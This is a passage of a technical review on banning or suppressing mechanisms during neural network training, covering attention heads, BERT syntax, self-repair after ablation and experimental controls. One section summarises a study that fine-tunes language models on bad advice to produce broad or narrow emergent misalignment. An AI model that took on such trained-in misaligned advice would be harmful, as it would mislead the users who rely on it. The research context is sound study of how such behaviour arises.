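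Language models have no single correct attention pattern to supply, so Baherwani and colleagues took patterns from later in training. They identified the first saved snapshot in which a Pythia model could do a task, such as continuing a numbered list, and inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the previous snapshot. This recovered most of the difference between the two snapshots in the probability of the right answer, without further training. Apparently, the earlier model could already use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens.

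Supplying a mechanism lets us estimate how long ordinary training spends building it. The delay caused by banning it depends instead on how long the network needs to build an alternative. A ban can therefore cause little delay even if the mechanism is very slow to form, provided an alternative would have been ready soon afterwards.

### Preference for a solution

Ordinary training shows which solution a network tends to learn, but not how hard the others are to find. Singh and colleagues trained eight networks, each with only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on throughout. All eight reached the same near-perfect training accuracy as the full network and took only somewhat longer. Full networks therefore don't need the several induction heads they normally develop to reach that accuracy.

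The order in which heads emerged was also a poor guide to how quickly each could learn alone. The head that learned fastest alone became the strongest in the full network. But the second head to emerge there, also the second strongest, was the third slowest to learn alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the first head may have made the second easier to learn. A head's success in the full network therefore depends on what else has formed, and is weak evidence of how quickly training could build it under a ban.

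A similar gap affects the comparison by Soligo and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Fine-tuning on bad advice usually leads to a general solution, emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues wanted a narrow one, a model that gives bad advice only in the field it trained on. They got one by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

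KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence compares the original model's probabilities with those of the model in training. If the original gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each and the model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 nats. It is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. Applied to text outside the chosen field, the penalty discourages the model from changing its behaviour there, while the ordinary loss still rewards bad advice within the field.

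This training succeeded, which proves that a narrow solution exists and that gradient descent can reach it with the penalty's help. Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The general one was more efficient, meaning that it achieved a lower training loss for the same size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that its performance dropped less when they perturbed it. Both properties help explain why ordinary fine-tuning ends up with the general solution.

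Efficiency and stability are only indirect evidence about search cost, because they are properties of finished solutions and search cost depends on the path to them. In the two-layer linear network, for example, two versions with identical outputs recovered from the same ban at very different speeds. Gradient descent usually moves sooner toward a solution that lowers the loss more per unit of change, and a stable solution is easier to reach and stay in, but neither property measures how many extra steps gradient descent needs to reach the narrow solution.

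Training may consistently produce one solution even when another takes only slightly longer to find. Suppose that ordinary training always finds solution A after 1,000 steps, and that a network barred from A finds solution B after 1,050. The ban lengthens training by only 5 per cent. Ordinary runs would still all end in A if B took 100,000 steps, so they can't show how much the ban slows training.

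Researchers could directly measure how much training it takes to find the narrow solution by setting a threshold for bad advice inside the field and a limit on misalignment outside it. They would count the steps until a model with the penalty met both conditions, over many seeds, and add the trials needed to find a penalty strength that works. They would then compare this total with the number of steps a model without the penalty takes to give equally bad advice inside the field. The ratio would still describe a guided search, because the penalty specifies where the model's behaviour must stay the same. Training on the bad advice alone may take far longer to find the narrow solution, or may never converge on it.

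## Lifting a ban part-way: stepping stones and competing strategies

Banning a mechanism for the whole of training can show that a network does worse without it, but not at what point in training the network needs it. Researchers can find that out by varying when the ban starts and stops. If a ban that starts late doesn't hurt performance, the network no longer needs the mechanism by then. If a ban at the start of training still hurts performance long after researchers lift it, the network missed something early on that it couldn't learn later. And if a network ends up better after an early ban than one trained without a ban, the mechanism was probably keeping the network from learning something more useful.

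A mechanism's effect can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes language models that score below chance for part of their training. In that period, copying a repeated name harms their answers because the computation that later suppresses the copying is still weak. A ban on copying would probably have different effects during and after that period.

### Needed early, but not at a fixed time

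Ranadive and colleagues varied when they banned class-selective neurons in image classifiers. They scored a neuron's selectivity as the difference between its average response to its favourite category and its average response to the others, divided by the sum of the two. A neuron that averages 3 for one category and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. They penalised selectivity in the first three of the network's four main blocks by adding 20 times the average score to the loss.

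| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, throughout | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Close to normal |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but back to normal by about epoch 20 |

The network apparently needs some training without the penalty, and one epoch is enough. This training doesn't have to come first, since networks recovered when it came after four penalised epochs. That fits a stepping stone better than a critical period, a stage of training after which a network can no longer make up for what it missed.

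The penalty may also have done harm simply because it was large, whatever it targeted. An average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, and a network guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories starts with an ordinary loss of only about 6.9. A penalty that large could disrupt a network that has not yet learned anything. A penalty one-twentieth as strong made little difference even when applied from the start, but it would also have left more selectivity in place.

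### Grammar-following attention in BERT

The best-known experiment with a temporary ban is the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which predates most other training-time bans on language models. They trained a 12-layer version of BERT on books and Wikipedia. BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

In the standard analysis of grammar, almost every word in a sentence depends on one other word, its parent. In "the small dog chased cats", "small" depends on "dog", and "cats" depends on "chased". During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in particular relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they find the best head for each type of relation and count how often its strongest attention link joins a word to its parent.

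They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

In ordinary training, the attention structure appeared abruptly around step 20,000. The loss fell steeply over the next 10,000 steps, and the grammar score jumped shortly after the structure formed. This order suggests that the structure makes the model's grammatical ability possible, but the order alone is weak evidence. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, the strength of the structure didn't correlate with the grammar score.

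The order could also reflect how much text each ability takes to learn. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and averaged the results over five runs. Grammar-following heads emerged sharply once the dataset was large enough. In an ordinary run, the amount of text seen grows with the number of steps, so one ability may follow another because it requires more text, even if it doesn't depend on the first.

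### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test whether the structure matters, Chen and colleagues changed the loss to

L + λ Σ γ(i, j), summed over every pair in which word j depends on word i,

γ(i, j) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ.

L is the ordinary loss, and αᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j. Each maximum is over all heads in all layers, so moving the pattern to another head doesn't avoid the penalty. Setting λ to 0.001 suppresses the structure, and a negative λ promotes it.

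The penalty can be large even though λ is small. A 400-word passage has nearly 400 such pairs, and each can contribute up to 2 before scaling by λ, so the penalty can add up to 0.8 to a loss of around 2.

The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
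| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Promoting the structure made the models much worse at predicting words but hardly changed their grammar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to pass some threshold, because the promoted models' grammar improved before their structure had finished forming. That would also explain the lack of correlation across the 25 seeds, if all those models had passed the threshold.

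### An alternative strategy

When Chen and colleagues permanently suppressed grammar-following attention, the loss curve bent sharply around step 6,000, long before the steep drop in ordinary training. The loss then fell much more gradually than in that drop. For a while, the suppressed models predicted words better than the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that suppression lets the models learn an alternative strategy that normally competes with grammar-following attention.

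They think this strategy relies on the broader context rather than local grammar. In tests on passages of different lengths, the suppressed models improved first on the longest passages and then on shorter and shorter ones. The models' attention also depended less on how close a word was.

This evidence fits the description, but it is less certain that the strategies compete. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty itself pushes attention towards more distant words. The models may have learned to use distant context early because of this push, rather than because the penalty removed a competing strategy.

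A temporary ban tests the competition more directly, because the penalty stops steering training once it is lifted. When Chen and colleagues set λ to zero after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at step 100,000 was 0.02 lower. But they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the lifting times they tried, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. By step 300,000, the two losses were equal. Brief suppression therefore seems to have sped up training slightly without leading to a better solution.

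### Lifting the ban too late

The longer the suppression lasted, the later the structure formed and the weaker it was. After long enough suppression, no clear jump occurred, and the models remained worse at predicting words than ordinary ones.

The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was forming. Models released then had a higher loss, a lower grammar score and lower scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than models released earlier or later. The length of the ban can't explain this, because longer bans did less damage. The time left to recover can't explain it either, because the pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after its release.

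Chen and colleagues suggest that a network is fragile while it is forming a new ability, so a disturbance then can do lasting harm. But the learning rate also differed between release times. It rose during the first 10,000 steps, and if it rose linearly, as is usual, it was at 30 per cent of its peak at step 3,000 and 60 per cent at step 6,000. The first 3,000 steps would then amount to only about 450 steps at the peak rate, which may be one reason such a short ban did no harm. Researchers could test the fragility explanation by changing the learning rate so that the alternative strategy forms at a different time, then checking whether the worst release time shifts with it.

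### Is there a critical period?

Chen and colleagues write that a critical learning period ends when the alternative strategy appears. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the phases they suppressed would not count as critical periods, because models acquire the structure as soon as the penalty allows it. The second description fits only the models in which the structure was suppressed briefly.

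The idea of a critical period comes from experiments that corrupted the data at the start of training. According to Ranadive and colleagues, this permanently reduced the network's final performance. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment and found that the damage could be almost entirely prevented by simple changes to the training settings, such as using a cyclic learning rate, which repeatedly returns to a high value.

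Some apparent critical periods, possibly including BERT's, may therefore be a product of the learning-rate schedule. Chen and colleagues write that the jump in structure becomes impossible after prolonged suppression, but they changed only λ when they lifted the ban. The structure's failure to return supports a search claim about their schedule and training length. An obvious next test would be to raise the learning rate when the ban is lifted.

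### Does grammar need this attention?

Chen and colleagues' results are weaker than their conclusion that syntactic attention structure is necessary for grammatical ability and not merely vestigial. The results are also weaker than Şahin and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as a documented case in which one development is a prerequisite for another.

Grammatical abilities declined under permanent suppression but didn't disappear. The suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' advantage over the chance score of 0.5 at step 100,000, and about half at step 300,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model "eventually discovers alternative ways to represent some of" these abilities.

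The penalty also affects more than specialised heads. To judge whether "the dogs bark" is grammatical, a model has to compare the verb with its subject, and the penalty discourages every head from using the simplest method, which is to attend from one to the other. The lower scores could therefore come from losing a useful path for information, even if the specialised structure had no special role. Training a model with the same penalty on unrelated word pairs, matched for distance, would help to show how much of the damage depends on grammar.

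Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect something closely related to the structure. Their main defence is that when they shifted the onset of the structure, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it. This makes a coincidence less likely, but the penalty could be shifting the timing of both through the same change in attention.

Their figures also contain a better argument that the suppressed models were worse at grammar in particular, and not just behind in training. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss as ordinary models after 100,000 steps (1.76 and 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score (0.73 and 0.74). But the suppressed models scored 0.62 on BLiMP, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary models. The evidence is moderate, since the difference of 0.12 is only a little more than twice its standard error.

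Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) later found the same pattern in another kind of model. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, they applied a similar penalty throughout the training of two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens. With λ at 0.001, grammar-following attention rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ at 0.01 it hardly appeared. The stronger penalty also reduced the BLiMP score more. The repeated finding makes a chance result less likely, but both penalties discourage the same direct attention between related words, so the cause of the decline is still uncertain.

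The two studies support the claim that models learn grammar less well when a penalty discourages attention between related words. They don't show that a model must develop specialised grammatical heads before it can learn grammar.

### Better by another measure

Aoyama and Wilcox wanted to explain why language models become worse at predicting how people read. People usually spend longer on words they don't expect, so a model's probabilities can help predict reading times. In ordinary training, these predictions improve at first, peak at about the time specialised heads form, and then level off or get worse.

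Suppressing grammar-following attention generally made the models fit human reading times better by the end of training, although it didn't always eliminate the decline in fit. It also made them worse at grammar, so whether a mechanism prevents a model from learning something better depends on what the researchers measure.

Ablation had not revealed this effect. When Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time from trained models, they found no correlation between how specialised a head was and how its removal affected the fit that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They suggest that forming specialised heads changes what a model learns afterwards, and that removing a head after training cannot undo this change.

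### A strategy that appears first but isn't needed

Competing strategies can also help each other, as Singh and colleagues showed with two-layer transformers in *Strategy Coopetition* (2025). The models labelled a picture of a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples, one of which always belonged to the same class as the new picture. There were 12,800 classes with 20 pictures each, and every class kept its label throughout training.

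A network can solve this task by finding the matching picture in the prompt and copying its label, which is in-context learning. It can also remember which label belongs to the new picture's class and look for that label in the prompt, a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. They swapped the labels in the prompt to tell the two strategies apart. A network using in-context learning then gives the swapped label, while one using the hybrid strategy gives the remembered one.

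In-context learning appeared first. It coexisted with the hybrid strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then the hybrid took over completely. An observer might conclude that in-context learning was a stepping stone to the hybrid.

Singh and colleagues tested this by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. In-context learning never emerged, but the hybrid strategy developed on nearly the usual schedule. A strategy can therefore regularly precede another without being necessary for it. (Şahin and colleagues' finding that few-shot learning developed on time despite reduced copying points the same way for language models.)

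The first-layer heads had also changed roles, switching from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads copied labels under both strategies and changed little. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier snapshots, every snapshot from after the initial plateau behaved as it had before the swap.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, partly because some heads changed from the first role to the second. First-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' networks also changed roles, but blocking the earlier role hardly affected the later one. A change of role is therefore weak evidence that a network needed the earlier role.

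### How a rival can help

The dependence ran partly the other way, with the later strategy helping the earlier one. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data with randomly changing labels, where only in-context learning works. In-context learning developed very slowly, even without a competitor. The network learned quickly when they gave it the second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run and held them fixed.

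Those weights came from a network that had itself used in-context learning earlier, so they might have retained some of what it learned then. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on data that the hybrid strategy could solve and in-context learning could not. They took its second-layer weights at different stages of training and again tested whether they helped a new network learn in context. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences helped. Earlier weights were probably too undeveloped, and later ones too specialised.

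They also took snapshots of the hybrid-only network and continued training them on the ordinary data, which allows both strategies. In-context learning appeared temporarily when training continued from early snapshots, but not from later ones. A strategy that has already formed can therefore prevent a competing one from developing, regardless of the training step.

A competing strategy may also have kept the structure from forming in BERT after long suppression, but the explanation can't be only that this strategy already solved the task. In the image-labelling task, the hybrid strategy left almost no error for in-context learning to correct. The BERT models still had a higher loss than ordinary ones after suppression ended, so the missing structure could have lowered it. The alternative strategy may have been using the heads that the structure required, or the learning rate may have been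 wrong for rebuilding them.

### Changing which strategy wins

Singh and colleagues summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + κa²d².

The product abc represents in-context learning, and dbc represents the hybrid strategy. Both products contain b and c, just as both strategies use the second layer, so progress on either one helps the other. The last term penalizes having both a and d, just as a first-layer head that attends more to one position must attend less to others.

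The loss is μ if training completes only in-context learning (a = b = c = 1 and d = 0), and zero if it completes only the hybrid (d = b = c = 1 and a = 0). In the full model, d has 160 entries and a has 20, so the hybrid takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore appears first, but the hybrid eventually replaces it when μ is above zero. When μ is zero, both strategies can reach zero loss, and the one learned faster stays.

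The model predicts that in-context learning should last if it works as well as the hybrid. In-context learning normally has to match two different pictures of the same character, which is harder than recalling a fixed label. Singh and colleagues made the matching easier by using exactly the same picture in both places. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network, and in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs it showed no sign of declining by the end of training. This result is good evidence for the model, although it tests only one of the model's assumptions.

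Researchers can also change which strategy a network adopts by changing how fast it learns each one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks either memorised their training data or developed an induction head, with few cases in between. The outcome depended on a threshold in the training setup. Reweighting the induction circuit's gradients to slow only that circuit's learning moved the threshold without changing the architecture.

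A temporary ban can handicap a mechanism in the same way. If the rival strategy forms during the ban, the banned mechanism may never appear, even though every solution containing it is available after the ban ends.

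## Controls that decide what a success or a failure shows

A network trained under a ban may reach the performance threshold because the ban leaked, not because the network found another way to do the task. Dhawan found such a leak while looking for small sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour of a fruit-fly vision model on their own. When Dhawan cut all the other connections, a search of up to 60 connections found no set that worked in any of ten models. When Dhawan instead replaced each of the other signals with its average over the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16 cases, the connections didn't link the model's light-sensitive cells to its output, and the averages had let information about the clip through.

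A ban can also block one form of a mechanism while the network learns to perform the same function in another form. The original manipulation check will miss this if it tests only for the banned form, so researchers should also test what the network does and train new detectors on its activity. Whether the new form counts as the banned mechanism depends on the definition they chose before training.

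A comparison between two kinds of network also depends on whether they were trained and tested under the same conditions. Dhawan compared the fly models with convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, using the same training task, loss and type of input. But the fly models had trained for 250,000 steps and the convolutional networks for 30,000. The surviving records also don't show which clips were used to train the fly models, so those models may already have seen some of the test clips. Dhawan therefore treats the accuracy comparison as descriptive.

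### Testing for "no difference"

Researchers often report that networks trained with and without the ban did not differ significantly, but this may only mean that they trained too few networks. An equivalence test is stricter. Before training, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would still call negligible. Afterwards they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' averages, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

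Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points of accuracy, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five seeds per condition, the interval extends about 2.4 points on either side of the observed difference, so even identical averages would not establish equivalence. With 20 seeds per condition, it extends about 1.1 points, so an observed difference of half a point would establish equivalence. If the true difference is zero, researchers need about 18 seeds per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of establishing it.

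The margin also has to be smaller than the damage from ablating the mechanism in an ordinary network. Otherwise, a network that lost the mechanism and replaced it with nothing could pass the test.

Even if a network trained under the ban succeeds and passes every check, the ordinary network may still use the mechanism, because it may never have developed a substitute.

### Genetic compensation

Geneticists have faced this problem for decades. They can disable a gene (a knockout) or reduce how much of its product the cells make (a knockdown), and the two methods sometimes give different results.

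Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a gene active in zebrafish blood vessels, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). Knockdown embryos had severe blood-vessel defects. Knockout embryos looked almost normal, apart from brain haemorrhages in fewer than 5 per cent, and grew into fertile adults. Someone who had seen only the knockouts might have concluded that ordinary fish don't use the gene.

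To rule out that the knockdown chemical was damaging something else, the researchers first injected it into the offspring of fish parents that each had one working copy of *egfl7*. Normally, a quarter of the offspring have two working copies, half have one and a quarter have none. A chemical that acts only through *egfl7* should do little to embryos with no working copy. Of 32 embryos with defects, 17 had two working copies, 12 had one and 3 had none. If side effects alone had caused the defects, the counts would have been about 8, 16 and 8. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 affected embryos had no working copy.

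A different knockdown method, which blocks the copying of the gene into messenger RNA, also caused defects, but a control version aimed at the opposite DNA strand did not.

Rossi and colleagues then looked for a substitute among more than 6,000 proteins. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly between knockouts and ordinary embryos. It was more than five times as abundant in the knockouts, but did not rise significantly in the knockdowns. When the researchers gave knockdown embryos messenger RNA for Emilin3 or the related Emilin2, a significant proportion no longer had circulatory defects. This is good evidence that the knockouts had a substitute that could prevent the circulatory defects. A further test would be to remove the emilins from the knockouts and see whether the defects appear.

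*Mechanotransduction and cell fate* argues that a claim of compensation needs evidence that the substitute pathway is actually engaged, and that knockout studies rarely provide it. Compensation also isn't universal. In *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026) examined 282 wild yeast strains carrying 2,863 mutations that cut proteins short, and found no clear sign of the kind of compensation seen in zebrafish.

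### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

An organism or a neural network that developed without a part may work well even though an ordinary one relies on that part, so the timing of the removal can matter for both. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, cite findings that mice lacking the gene *Pkm2* from conception are viable and fertile, whereas deleting the gene in cultured mouse cells stops the cells from dividing.

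The analogy does not extend to the cause of the compensation. In a network, the error created by the ban causes the rerouting. In the zebrafish, the knockdown began at the one-cell stage, so both the knockdown and the knockout embryos developed with little or none of the protein, yet only the knockouts compensated.

El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, describe the trigger as the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, which makes genes with similar sequences more active. Deleting a gene completely leaves no faulty RNA to break down, so it doesn't trigger the response and tends to do more harm. In mouse cells with a faulty gene for the protein actin, a related gene stayed more active even when the researchers added a working copy of the faulty one. Gradient descent has no counterpart to this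 response, because a ban that leaves the loss unchanged creates no new error to correct.

The way researchers disable a gene can change what they conclude about it. In *Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells*, cutting into a gene's coding sequence improved the function of immune cells that kill other cells, but blocking the gene's protein with a chemical or targeting the stretch of DNA that switches the gene on did not. Researchers who ban a mechanism in a neural network have a similar reason to try more than one kind of ban.

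### Self-repair after ablation

Language models can also compensate for an ablation without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally counteract the leading answer, counteracted it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have taught it to compensate.

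Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

A logit is a token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after a head is ablated, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct contribution to the logit. If ablation removes a contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

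Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and attributed perhaps 30 per cent of it to LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual-stream vector, and LayerNorm's rescaling then amplifies what is left.

Self-repair can hide a mechanism almost completely. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce "Mary". The correct name's lead over the other name was 2.57, and ablating all three heads lowered it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

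The backups do so little in the intact model that single ablations tend to miss them. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. Known backups ranked higher in 94 per cent of their pairings with other heads, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model.

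Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in were already active. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

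contribution = own + γλ.

If own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. Its response to the signal never changed, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights of this kind, with a negative γ. That share may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

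Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch. Rushing and Nanda had thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The new results make a single explanation more plausible, but they come from true-or-false judgements and the GPT-2 name task, so self-repair on ordinary text may still have several causes.

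Researchers can measure what a mechanism contributes in an ordinary network by ablating it while holding later components at their normal outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had identified, the correct name's lead fell sharply. If a ban starts partway through training, researchers should also measure performance before the next training step. Any compensation at that point is self-repair, since rerouting can only develop with further training.

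### Four causes of failure

A network may fail under a ban for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

| Possible cause | Test | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| No solution exists under the ban | Prove it, or build a solution by hand | A proof confirms this cause, and a hand-built solution rules it out |
| A solution exists, but training didn't find it | Retune and train for longer | A success confirms it, while more failures only raise the lower limit on the search cost |
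| Training can reach a solution but not stay there | Start training from a known solution, with the ban in place | If performance collapses, that solution is unstable at those settings |
| The ban damaged something else | Train under a sham ban of the same size | If the sham ban causes similar failures, general damage may explain them |

A hand-built solution has to fit the network that failed. The theorem by Dong and colleagues about frozen random heads wouldn't be enough, because it allows any number of heads. If researchers try to build a solution and can't, that doesn't prove that none exists.

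Starting from a known solution can also reveal what a search missed. Dhawan tried to preserve the fly models' direction tuning by adding single connections to a fixed core, but failed in all ten models within the limit of 60 additions. A search that added whole cell types had succeeded in six of them. When Dhawan pruned the unneeded connections from those cell types, only 13 to 31 additions remained, so the single-connection search had missed sets well within its limit in those six models.

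For the stability test, researchers should add a little noise to the known solution, because gradient descent doesn't move weights whose gradient is exactly zero. Near a solution, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The displacement shrinks if ηh is between 0 and 2 and grows if it is above 2. A lower learning rate can therefore make an unstable solution stable.

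A sham ban should match the real one in more than the number of components it affects. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets exposed the known backups no better than chance, so the result depended on which heads were removed. If the real ban changes during training, as a repeated projection does, the sham ban should follow the same schedule.

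Dhawan's random sets of cell types were much easier to beat. They scored zero in 989 of 1,000 draws, so the known motion pathway could outscore them without working well. The pathway outscored all 20 of its random sets in 35 of the 50 models, but met the tuning criterion in only four.

### An invented case

Suppose researchers train two-layer transformers on the induction task. They ban previous-token heads by blocking all first-layer attention to the previous token. In ordinary training, all 20 runs reach 99 per cent accuracy, after 4,000 steps on average. Under the ban, none of 20 runs reaches that accuracy within 20,000 steps.

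The first control is a network built by hand. It uses the kind of induction circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, which finds where the current token appeared earlier and attends to the position after it. The network answers all 10,000 test sequences correctly, so a solution that obeys the ban exists.

Next they add a little noise to the solution's weights and continue training under the ban. At the original learning rate of 0.1, accuracy falls below 99 per cent within 100 steps in all ten runs. At 0.03, all ten runs stay above 99 per cent for 20,000 steps. The steepest curvature is 25, so each step multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.5 at the higher rate and by 0.25 at the lower one. The original runs therefore could not have kept this solution, and they probably never found it, since their accuracy never rose above 40 per cent.

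The researchers then train from new random weights at the lower rate, for up to 200,000 steps. Seven of the 20 runs with the ban succeed, after 90,000 steps on average. Including the steps used by the 13 runs that don't succeed, training takes about 460,000 steps per success. Ordinary training, tried at the same learning rates, still does best at 0.1, so a success takes about 115 times as many steps with the ban as without it.

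For a sham ban, the researchers block first-layer attention to the token five places back. At the original settings, 18 of 20 runs succeed, so blocking one position does little general damage. But the preceding token may be useful for more purposes than a token five places back, so they also keep the real ban on attention to the preceding token and add the previous token's identity directly to each token's vector, much as Rossi and colleagues supplied Emilin to the knockdown embryos. All 20 runs then succeed, after about 3,000 steps, which shows that the missing information caused the original failure.

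The task therefore doesn't require previous-token heads in this architecture, but training without them is much slower and needs a lower learning rate.

### How far a verdict carries over

Even with good controls, a result may apply only to the kind of network, the intervention and the trained solution that were tested. Dhawan's *FlyHack* study varied all three.

Dhawan measured how much the input had to change to reverse a network's estimate of the direction of motion. The fly models, whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, withstood about twice as large a change as convolutional networks with the same number of weights. Much of this gap closed when Dhawan used larger convolutional networks, so much of it may not come from the fly's wiring.

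The choice of intervention mattered too. Dhawan removed each of 604 groups of connections in turn, either by cutting it or by replacing its signal with an average from other clips. A common shortcut is to estimate these effects from gradients. Gradient estimates designed for cutting had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the measured effects of cutting, but only 0.13 with those of averaging. They still ranked the most important connections highly, so the choice of intervention changed the estimated sizes of the effects more than it changed which connections looked important.

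The search for a small set of cell types that preserved direction tuning succeeded in 25 of the 50 separately trained fly models. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 successful sets, but the other cell types varied. With only one model, Dhawan could have found such a set or failed to find one.

### Reporting checklist

- State the claim, including the architecture, the kind of training and the budget it covers.
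- Give the definition of the mechanism and the threshold for its presence, and say whether you fixed them before training.
- Describe where, when and how the ban applied, and report the manipulation check on both training and test data.
- Say how you looked for the same function in another form.
- List what the banned and ordinary runs shared, including data, steps and tuning trials, and what differed.
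- Report every seed, including failed and unfinished runs.
- If the ban made no difference, give the margin and the confidence interval.
- If training failed, report the test for each of the four causes, or say that you did not run it.
- Describe the sham ban and the quantities on which it matched the real one.
- If you make a claim about the ordinary network, report an ablation of that network, what replaced the missing signal, and whether later components could compensate.
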